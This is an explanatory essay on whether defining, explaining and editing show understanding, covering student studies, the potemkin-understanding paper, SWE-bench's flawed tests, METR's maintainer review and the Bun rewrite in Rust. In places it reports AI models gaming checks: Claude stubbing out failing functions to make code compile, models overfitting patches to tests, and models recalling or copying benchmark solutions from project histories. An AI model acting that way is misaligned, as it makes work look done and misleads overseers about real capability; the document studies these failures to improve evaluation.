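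Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009), in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, found much the same pattern among 146 Python students. The students explained four short functions and wrote a program to find the items that appear exactly twice in a list. Of those who explained all four functions well, 70 per cent wrote a good program, compared with 33 per cent of those who explained two and one of the five who explained none. From these results, about half of the students who could write the program had explained all four functions, compared with a quarter of those who couldn't. An examiner who started with even odds that a student could write the program would therefore raise the probability to 0.67 after seeing a perfect explanation score. The relationship could be stronger in an ordinary class, because the researchers left out students who did badly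 on easier questions.

Lister and colleagues think that most students need some ability to trace and explain code before they can write it systematically, and that the three skills then develop together. Later studies with many more students have made the order less clear. *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compared 458 possible models of how four programming skills depend on each other, using exams from more than 600 students. The order that Lopez and colleagues proposed was not among the best-fitting models, although similar ones were. Fowler and colleagues point out that correlations from a single exam can't show which skill students need to learn first.

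Pradhan Newar, Fowler and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction*, tried to get at the order with a measure that gives different results in each direction. For two skills A and B, it is

conviction(A → B) = (share who can do A × share who cannot do B) ÷ share who can do A but not B.

Suppose that of 100 students, 50 can write code and 65 can trace it, with 5 able to write but not trace and 20 able to trace but not write. The conviction from writing to tracing is 0.50 × 0.35 ÷ 0.05, or 3.5, and from tracing to writing about 1.6. Hardly anyone can write without being able to trace, which suggests that tracing comes first. Results from the real exams also suggested this order. For explaining, the order depended on the pass mark. With the mean score as the pass mark, writing seemed to come before explaining, but with the median there was no clear order. Students also had several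 attempts at each writing question, with instant feedback, but only one at each explanation, which may have made explaining look like the more advanced skill.

Writing a short function from scratch differs from changing an existing program. Fowler and colleagues describe a study by a Japanese group, Yamamoto and colleagues, that did include questions about modifying code. It concluded that both modifying and writing code depend on being able to explain it, but Fowler and colleagues say the study had too few students to support such a complicated model. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that explaining code measures skill at writing it, but still little evidence that it measures skill at modifying it.

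### Explaining devices and finding faults in them

Explaining how something works can also correct a person's estimate of how well they understand it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) had people rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked and rated their understanding again, and the ratings fell. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

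The experiments didn't ask anyone to repair a zip, so they compare confidence with explanation and don't show how well explanation predicts repair. The drop in confidence may not be specific to the device being explained. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people also lowered their ratings after explaining something unrelated. An examiner should therefore mark the explanation itself and not rely on how much it lowers the subject's confidence.

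The overconfidence may come partly from confusing knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The Carnegie Foundation essay describes a similar gap in a sample of advanced graduate students in mathematics and science education, most of whom could do long division but couldn't explain why the method works. They would have passed any test that only asked for correct answers, but an examiner could check for the gap by asking them to adapt the method to numbers in another base, such as binary.

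In 1985, Nancy Morris and William Rouse reviewed experiments on how people find faults in equipment and concluded that instruction in theory was not an effective way to produce good troubleshooters. Training worked better when it gave people a procedure to follow or made them use their knowledge of the system to decide what to check next. The experiments compared training methods, so they don't show whether the people who could best explain a system were any better at finding its faults. But the result fits what happened with the fortress story, where people also needed prompting to use what they knew.

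## Language models asked to edit examples of concepts they can define

Explanation tests are especially easy for language models because the text they learn from is full of good definitions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. In one task, a model had to edit an example so that it fitted the concept or no longer did. The word "potemkin" comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

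### When an exam for people is valid for a model

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of structured ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

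To make this precise, they start with the set X of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each x in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f∗. The set Fₕ contains the interpretations that people might have, and Fₗ contains those that language models might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions such that

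if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f∗(x) for every x in S, then f = f∗.

No person who misinterprets a concept can answer every question in its keystone set S correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation f still differs from the correct interpretation f∗. Any x that the model gets wrong is a potemkin.

Suppose, to simplify, that people only ever have two wrong ideas about haikus: that the pattern is 5-8-5, and that any three-line poem counts. An examiner can then test a person's understanding with one question, by showing them a 5-8-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. Both wrong ideas lead to the answer yes, so anyone who says no has the right idea. But a model might have a different wrong idea, that any three-line poem with 17 syllables is a haiku. It would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18 syllables, but wrongly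 accept a 6-6-5 poem.

The formal result is that keystones are valid tests for models if Fₗ = Fₕ. The abstract contains the stronger claim that exams are valid only if models misunderstand concepts as people do, which doesn't follow. An exam would also work for a model with quite different misunderstandings if the exam's questions happened to catch them. An examiner can find out whether the questions catch them only by asking the model other questions as well.

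### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The dataset has 3,159 labelled points. The keystone for each concept was a request for a definition, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time.

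An examiner can't learn much about who understands from a test with a pass rate of 0.942. By Bayes' rule, the probability of understanding after a pass is at most the prior probability divided by the pass rate. An examiner who starts with a probability of 0.50 can therefore reach at most 0.50 ÷ 0.942, or 0.53.

The other tasks required the models to use the concepts. In classification, a model had to say whether an example was genuine. In generation, it had to produce an example under constraints, such as writing about friendship using dialogue and the word "gravity". The editing tasks differed by subject. For literature, the model filled a gap in a text. For game theory, it suggested changes that would turn a game into an example of a concept or stop it from being one. For biases, it wrote one line of dialogue that would introduce or remove a bias when added to a Reddit post.

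One editing item tested the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which, as GPT-4o correctly explained, the first and third lines rhyme and so do the second and fourth. The researchers gave it a four-line poem about a cat in winter, with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". The missing word had to rhyme with "out", and "about" would have worked. GPT-4o chose "soft", which nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost" instead. When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

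This is a very small modification test. The model can change only one word, so it can't damage the rest of the poem, and the gap marks where to make the change. The game theory items required more, because the model had to find a suitable change itself.

The researchers' main measure, the potemkin rate, is the share of answers that a model got wrong on concepts it had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version prints 0.44 for classification, but the seven models' scores in it average 0.55.)

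The classification figure is twice the actual error rate, because guessing can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets a share (1 − k) ÷ 2 of all the questions wrong. Doubling this gives 1 − k, the share it couldn't answer, so a score of 1 means it did no better than chance. The researchers didn't double the rates for the other two tasks, which had no yes-or-no answer. Without the doubling, the average error rates across the seven models were as follows.

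| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All answers | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Game theory accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject. Some of those edits were probably much easier than others. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and changing almost any single payoff breaks this. But turning an ordinary game into a zero-sum one requires every pair of payoffs to balance. The published rates combine edits in both directions, so they don't show how many of the successes came from the easier direction.

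### Objections to the potemkin study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the doubling seems designed to make the numbers bigger. The post halves all three rates, to 28, 20 and 20 per cent, but the researchers had doubled only the classification rate, so the other two should have stayed at 40. The doubling is reasonable, but it makes classification look like the task the models were worst at, when its undoubled error rate was the lowest of the three.

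A more serious objection in the post is that a definition isn't a keystone even for people, because students memorise definitions to pass exams. The results from the Java students described earlier support this, since they were much better at matching terms to definitions than at writing code. If people can define concepts they can't use, then a model that does the same does not have potemkin understanding by the paper's definition. The gap between defining and using concepts would still exist, but it wouldn't be unique to models.

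Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need several questions. In a simulation, they required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, then checked whether the model got ten more classifications right. The proportion that did so rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with all four extra questions, so a few questions about using a concept can double the value of a definition as a predictor. They call this gain modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a severe standard. A subject who gets each question right 91 per cent of the time would meet it only about 40 per cent of the time.

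The study had no human comparison group. To address the worry that people might fail the tasks too, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Because they chose the examples to make this point, the examples can't show how often people would fail the other tasks. Some tasks look hard for anyone. One asked for a three-by-three game with no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Two of the models failed every game theory generation task, but a person who can define Pareto optimality might well fail this one at the first attempt too. The LessWrong post's author also wanted a human baseline, but guessed that people would fail less than 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

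The post also ridicules the use of Reddit posts to test for biases. Psychologists decided which biases the Reddit posts showed and marked the models' edits. In one Reddit post, the writer complains that a boyfriend ranted for an hour about an actress. The model had to add a line making it obvious that the writer did not show naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. It suggested adding that perhaps he was just having a bad day. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether one charitable remark outweighs the suspicion in the rest of the post. Such disagreement can't explain the whole gap, because the answers in game theory don't depend on opinion and the models still got 42 per cent of the edits wrong there.

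### Comparing models with students

In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2024) gave people and models the same questions to test their understanding of two algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers by repeated division. The Ford-Fulkerson algorithm finds how much can flow through a network, such as a system of pipes, by repeatedly finding a route with spare capacity and sending more along it.

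Their scale has five levels. At level 1 the subject works out an easy case, such as the GCD of 24 and 15, and at level 2 a harder one, showing the steps. At level 3 the subject writes code. At level 4 the subject explains the algorithm to a particular audience or gives an example with a certain property. At level 5 the subject says what happens if someone changes the algorithm or its input.

One level 5 question is whether doubling the larger of two numbers always increases the number of divisions Euclid's algorithm needs. It doesn't, because the algorithm needs two divisions for 3 and 2 but only one for 6 and 2. The scale thus ranks reasoning about changes as a sign of deeper understanding than explaining. But the examiner describes the change and the subject works out its effects, so level 5 is closer to a prediction test than a modification test.

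The 23 students in the analysis, who had all said they understood their algorithm, did worse at each successive level, as expected from the scale. GPT-4 scored close to the ten doctoral students, although the students did better at level 5. The models did better than the 13 undergraduates at levels 3 to 5. Reid and Vempala warn against concluding that the models understood the algorithms better than undergraduates, because the groups were small and the students may have been tired.

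The models were better at explaining and discussing the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm than at mathematical tasks such as finding examples, while the students did about equally well on both. One question was to find a network where the algorithm would use exactly six routes. Six of the nine students who were given this question described a network with six separate routes from start to finish, and the other three didn't attempt it. None of the models' networks needed six routes.

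The models could also contradict their own working. Given a true statement about the GCD of three numbers, GPT-3.5 offered 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample. It calculated both sides of the equation as 2, then wrote that they were not equal.

### Models tested on their own answers

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for this kind of inconsistency more systematically. They asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its examples were genuine. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

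The researchers suggest that incoherence underlies many of the failures to use concepts. That explanation fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, which contradicted itself only about 2 per cent of the time but failed 52 per cent of the edits. A model can apply the same wrong idea consistently, as the imaginary model that counted 17 syllables did. It may also be easier for a model to judge simple examples that it chose itself than to repair someone else's.

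In a further test, after a model answered a benchmark question correctly, it wrote new questions on the same concept, answered them and marked its own answers. The marking was wrong or inconsistent in about 31 per cent of cases, which the researchers double to 0.62. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong.

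In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had five models each explain 280 concepts from 14 subjects. Each model then wrote multiple-choice questions based on its explanations and later answered them without seeing the explanations. The models scored lower on these questions than on MMLU-Pro, a standard benchmark covering the same subjects.

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro interpret the drop as a gap between explaining a concept and comprehending it. But the models also wrote the questions and the answer key, which removes much of the control that a modification test is supposed to provide. The researchers acknowledge that low scores could come from bad explanations or badly written questions. They also suggest using the test to rank models without an outside set of questions. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with MMLU-Pro scores, so they accounted for about 13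 per cent of the variation in those scores.

### Good work and wrong answers about it

A model can also do a task well and then fail questions about the result. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without needing to understand it, because their training rewards them directly for reproducing such work. If g is a subject's score for producing work on a task t, and u is its score for understanding that kind of work, their hypothesis is

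if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is some reasonably large amount. So when a person and a model produce equally good work, the person should understand it noticeably better.

In one study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising an article or continuing a conversation. On 10 of them, at least one of the models did better than people at writing a response but worse at picking the correct response from a list. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate with both kinds of wrong option.

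The models also often made mistakes about text they had just written. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then said they had sketched only one. People answered questions about the models' text more accurately. West and colleagues assumed that people would do very well on questions about their own writing, but didn't test this. Their image experiments are weaker evidence for the paradox, because one model made the pictures and different models answered questions about them, which doesn't show that any one model makes pictures better than it understands them.

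These results suggest that a good edit, like a good definition, is not enough to show that a model understands a concept. The model may have seen enough similar edits in training to produce another without being able to say whether it is right. Examiners shouldn't expect this pattern everywhere, though. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that models typically check answers better than they produce them, and treats the generative AI paradox as a reversal of the usual order. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recommends testing how well a model combines its understanding across different abilities, and supplementing exams with methods that look inside the model.

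### Whether the gap has closed

All of these experiments used models that are now long out of date. No one appears to have published a repeat of the potemkin editing tasks on the leading models of 2026, so their failure rate is unknown. Related work from 2026 shows that a gap generally remains between what models know and what they can apply, although it was small in the best models tested.

The closest evidence comes from *KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean-language questions that keeps the required knowledge the same across three levels while making it harder to apply. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37 per cent of errors at the easiest level and 77 per cent at the hardest. When given the knowledge they needed, eight models scored between 63 and 94 per cent at the hardest level. Also telling them how to apply it raised accuracy by another 3 to 15 percentage points,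 much as a hint helped the people who remembered the fortress story.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared two smaller models on problems about competing firms choosing where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30 per cent of cases but carried one out only once in 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one version of the experiment it described a correct strategy in 26 per cent of cases and carried one out equally often. Although these rates were equal, in 15 per cent of cases it described a correct strategy and failed to carry it out.

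The 94.2 per cent figure may overstate how well models can define the concepts. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term was used in the wrong context, but couldn't reliably judge whether a definition was right. They sometimes rejected correct definitions because of problems they had made up. As a quick check before asking for edits to examples, an examiner could therefore give the model several slightly altered definitions and ask it to correct the wrong ones.

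## Coding models asked to repair real software

The edits in the potemkin study involved a word, a line of dialogue or a few payoffs. To repair real software, a model has to find the fault in a program that may be hundreds of thousands of lines long and fix it without breaking anything else. The best-known test of this ability is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from faults that people have already repaired.

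### How a SWE-bench task works

Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. In one, someone reported that the web framework Django accepts usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

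Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a text but also just before a final newline. The human repair simply replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

The model's patch must pass every test in two sets. The new tests, which usually come from the human repair, fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code. For example, one could check that Django rejects a username with a newline at the end. The regression tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing, which catches side effects. The model never sees the new tests, though it can run code and write its own tests.

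A model could look up the human repair in the project's later history. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs the test, describes deleting that history and cutting off network access to prevent this.

SWE-bench has two well-known successors. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept the 500 that seemed fair, which became SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public.

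### Two patches that pass the same tests

Suppose a website uses this function to work out how many pages it needs for a list of items:

```
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page
```

The `//` operator divides and discards the remainder, so with ten items per page, 11 items get only one page. A user reports that the eleventh item never appears. One patch rounds up:

```
def page_count(items, per_page):
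    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

Another adds a page only if exactly one item is left over:

```
def page_count(items, per_page):
    if items % per_page == 1:
        return items // per_page + 1
    return items // per_page
```

The new tests check 11 and 21 items, and the regression tests check 10 and 20.

| Items, at ten per page | Tested? | Original | Rounding up | One left over |
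|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Yes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | Yes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 | No | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Both patches pass all four tests, but with the second one, the last five of 25 items never appear. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. A plausible patch overfits if it works on the tests that guided it but not more generally.

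Overfitting was a problem for automatic repair long before language models could write code. GenProg, a tool from before 2015, made random changes to a program by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program, and kept changes that passed the tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, evaluated GenProg on small programs from a first programming class, using one set of tests to guide the repairs and an independent set to check them. The median GenProg patch passed all of the first set but only 75 per cent of the second. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, although they could see only how many tests they had passed.

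In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined GenProg's results on larger programs. Earlier work had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 faults, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. For 37 of the 55, the patches did not give the right output on the test inputs, because some of the test scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting something the program could do.

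Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality from a program. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 faults and correct ones for three, slightly better than GenProg on both counts. Kali did not understand the programs, so its results provide a direct estimate of the pass rate without understanding. That rate was 26 per cent with the tests alone and 3 per cent when people also checked the patches. If a subject who understands the program succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a pass raises an examiner's belief that the subject understands it from 0.50 to 0.76 with the tests alone, and to 0.97 with the human check. These figures would differ for other faults and tests.

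Language models also overfit. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to repair 449 faults using tests that an AI system had written. Of the patches that passed those tests, 22 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33 per cent of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. The models then revised their patches using the results of the AI-written tests. This raised the number of Claude's patches that passed both sets of tests from 179 to 187, but also raised the number that passed only the AI-written tests from 50 to 64.

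### What maintainers would accept

Hidden tests are stricter than tests the model can see, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, may be stricter still. In March 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, and why. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and METR didn't tell them which patches were human.

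The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human one. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50 per cent. The automatic scores don't need this adjustment, because all of the human patches pass the tests.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23 per cent of all attempts, or 33 per cent after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

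The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. It also relies on a baseline of only 47 human patches, and METR did not account for the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't properly fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these problems varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its patches passed without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude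 Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

The first two reasons mean the tests missed a functional fault. The third is closer to Naur's complaint about changes that work but don't fit the program, although a model that understands the code can still break a project's style rules.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after maintainers comment on it, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use and may have recognised some of the old human patches, but METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The study covered a quarter of the benchmark's projects, and all five models are now well out of date.

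### Tests that fail good patches

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. It checked this assumption on a few failed patches and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much bigger problem among the hardest tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, that is about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

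The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was tests that required details specific to the human repair. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, one human patch to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the task described only one of them but tested all three.

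Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for over-strict tests in both benchmarks. They gave two AI models the issue and tests for each task and asked whether a reasonable, correct patch could fail. Among tasks whose tests were already known to be over-strict or sound, the two models together flagged 89 per cent of the over-strict ones and 4 per cent of the sound ones. They flagged 23 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35 per cent of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The 30 best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved, on average, 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the rest.

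Hard tasks might attract more flags for other reasons, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests. Of 2,186 patches that had failed, 61 per cent then passed. Some of these may be wrong patches that the looser tests let through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches on those tasks passed, less than half the rate for the flagged tasks. Many of the patches rejected on flagged tasks were therefore probably correct.

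### Tests that pass bad patches

Tests can also be too weak, like the four for `page_count`. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20 per cent) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. But making tests stronger can also make them unfair. The researchers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the human repair.

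Another study, PatchDiff, ran all of the developers' available tests on 877 patches that had passed, and found that 68 were wrong. The researchers also searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the human repair, and found some for 260 patches. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. An issue often doesn't say what should happen in an unusual case, so there may be no definite answer as to whether a patch is right.

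Over-strict tests lower a model's total score and weak ones raise it, so the total could be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. The errors don't cancel out for an examiner judging a single patch. With the invented rates used at the start, a pass raised the examiner's belief that the model understands the code from 0.50 to 0.80. If weak tests double the pass rate for models that don't understand to 40 per cent, a pass raises that belief only to 0.67. If over-strict tests instead cut the pass rate for models that do understand from 80 to 50 per cent, a pass still raises it to 0.71, but a fail lowers it to 0.38 rather than 0.20.

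### Remembered and copied repairs

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the reference number of the Django username task, reproduced the issue and the repair, including the change from `$` to `\Z`. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled another repair down to a comment in the deleted code, and GPT-5.2 reproduced one exactly from a short hint. A model that remembers the change to `\Z` can pass the username task without knowing how the two symbols differ.

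Over-strict tests make this problem worse. A model is unlikely to choose the name `get_annotation` unless it remembers the repair to the diagram tool, so passing such a task can be better evidence of memory than of understanding. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the Django version that had introduced it.

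In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on the public Pro tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

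Some of the broken tasks were easy to pass because their tests barely checked the requested feature. This was the main flaw in 9.4 per cent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 per cent according to the AI-assisted review. The other flaws were over-strict tests, instructions that left out something the tests required, and misleading instructions, any of which can make a good patch fail.

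These figures make a score of 80.3 per cent look suspicious. By the engineers' count, 24.7 per cent of the tasks had flaws of these other types, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 75.3 per cent. At least five points of the top score therefore came from supposedly unfair tasks, or nearly four points by the AI-assisted count. Some of those tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought, or the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the repair or found it somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

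### The rewrite of Bun

Models may be good at changing software even though the benchmarks have problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a change thousands of times larger than a typical SWE-bench repair. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. With Sumner supervising, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

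Bun's tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. On Linux alone, they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Claude worked until the new version passed the whole suite on every platform, with no tests missing or switched off. Two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code.

Claude also took a shortcut much like Kali's. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile into a form the computer could run, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours.

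After the new version had passed every test, the team found 19 faults that the old one didn't have. One came from a line that checked a condition and, as part of the check, added a file to the list that Bun uses to reload web pages during development. Claude translated the check into `debug_assert!`, which looks almost the same. But Rust leaves out everything inside a `debug_assert!` when it builds the version for users, so Bun stopped adding the file and reloading broke for some projects. Claude could probably have stated this rule if asked, but translating the line correctly required noticing that the rule applied there.

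The nineteen known faults amount to about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Claude could hardly have done this without working out what most of the old code did. It didn't need to understand why Bun was designed as it was, because Sumner kept the design and had Claude translate file by file. He also spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and corrected the process when it went wrong. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, from a newsletter for software engineers, that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Much of the understanding behind the rewrite therefore came from Sumner, and some of the knowledge of what Bun was supposed to do came from the tests.

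### Repair benchmarks in late 2026

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and OpenAI recommends neither it nor SWE-Bench Pro. One group has revised 102 of the Pro tasks, most of them because the tests were too narrow. No other repair benchmark seems to have won general trust yet. The company Snorkel AI says its own benchmark, *Senior SWE-Bench*, uses tests that adapt to the submitted solution and also scores code quality, which would address two of the main complaints.

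*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for the purpose, 76 of which stay private so that models can't learn them. The grading includes conditions based on what a maintainer would reject. For nearly half of the tasks, Pigott also supplies alternative correct patches, lazy patches and patches designed to fool the grader, and the grader has to classify them all correctly. This check would have exposed the weak tests for `page_count` before anyone used them on a model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent, with partial credit for incomplete work. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts.

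Passing a task like this is good evidence that the model found the relevant code and understood it well enough to change it. How much of the program the model has to understand depends on the task. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while the median engineer-written reference solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471. SWE-bench doesn't ask models to explain their patches, so its scores can't show whether models are better at explaining a repair than at making one.

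An examiner could also ask the model to write tests that distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. Someone who saw that the fault in `page_count` concerned remainders in general would think of trying 25 items. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks for this ability with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches. Wu and colleagues report that the best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the human repair for 59 per cent of the tasks, but those tests also classified every sampled patch correctly for only 9 per cent. This standard is severe, because a system fails a task if it misjudges a single patch. A patch counted as correct if it passed the original benchmarks' tests, so a model could lose marks for spotting a fault that those tests had missed.

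## Coding models asked to find faults planted in a program

In fault injection, the examiner deliberately puts an error into a working program and asks the model to find or repair it. The faulty program is usually new to the model, whereas the model may already have seen the repair for a fault taken from a real project. The examiner knows exactly what is wrong, has a correct repair in the original program, and can set the difficulty by choosing the type of error. In one set of Python programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet located 86 per cent of swapped operators but only 10 per cent of errors in true-or-false conditions.

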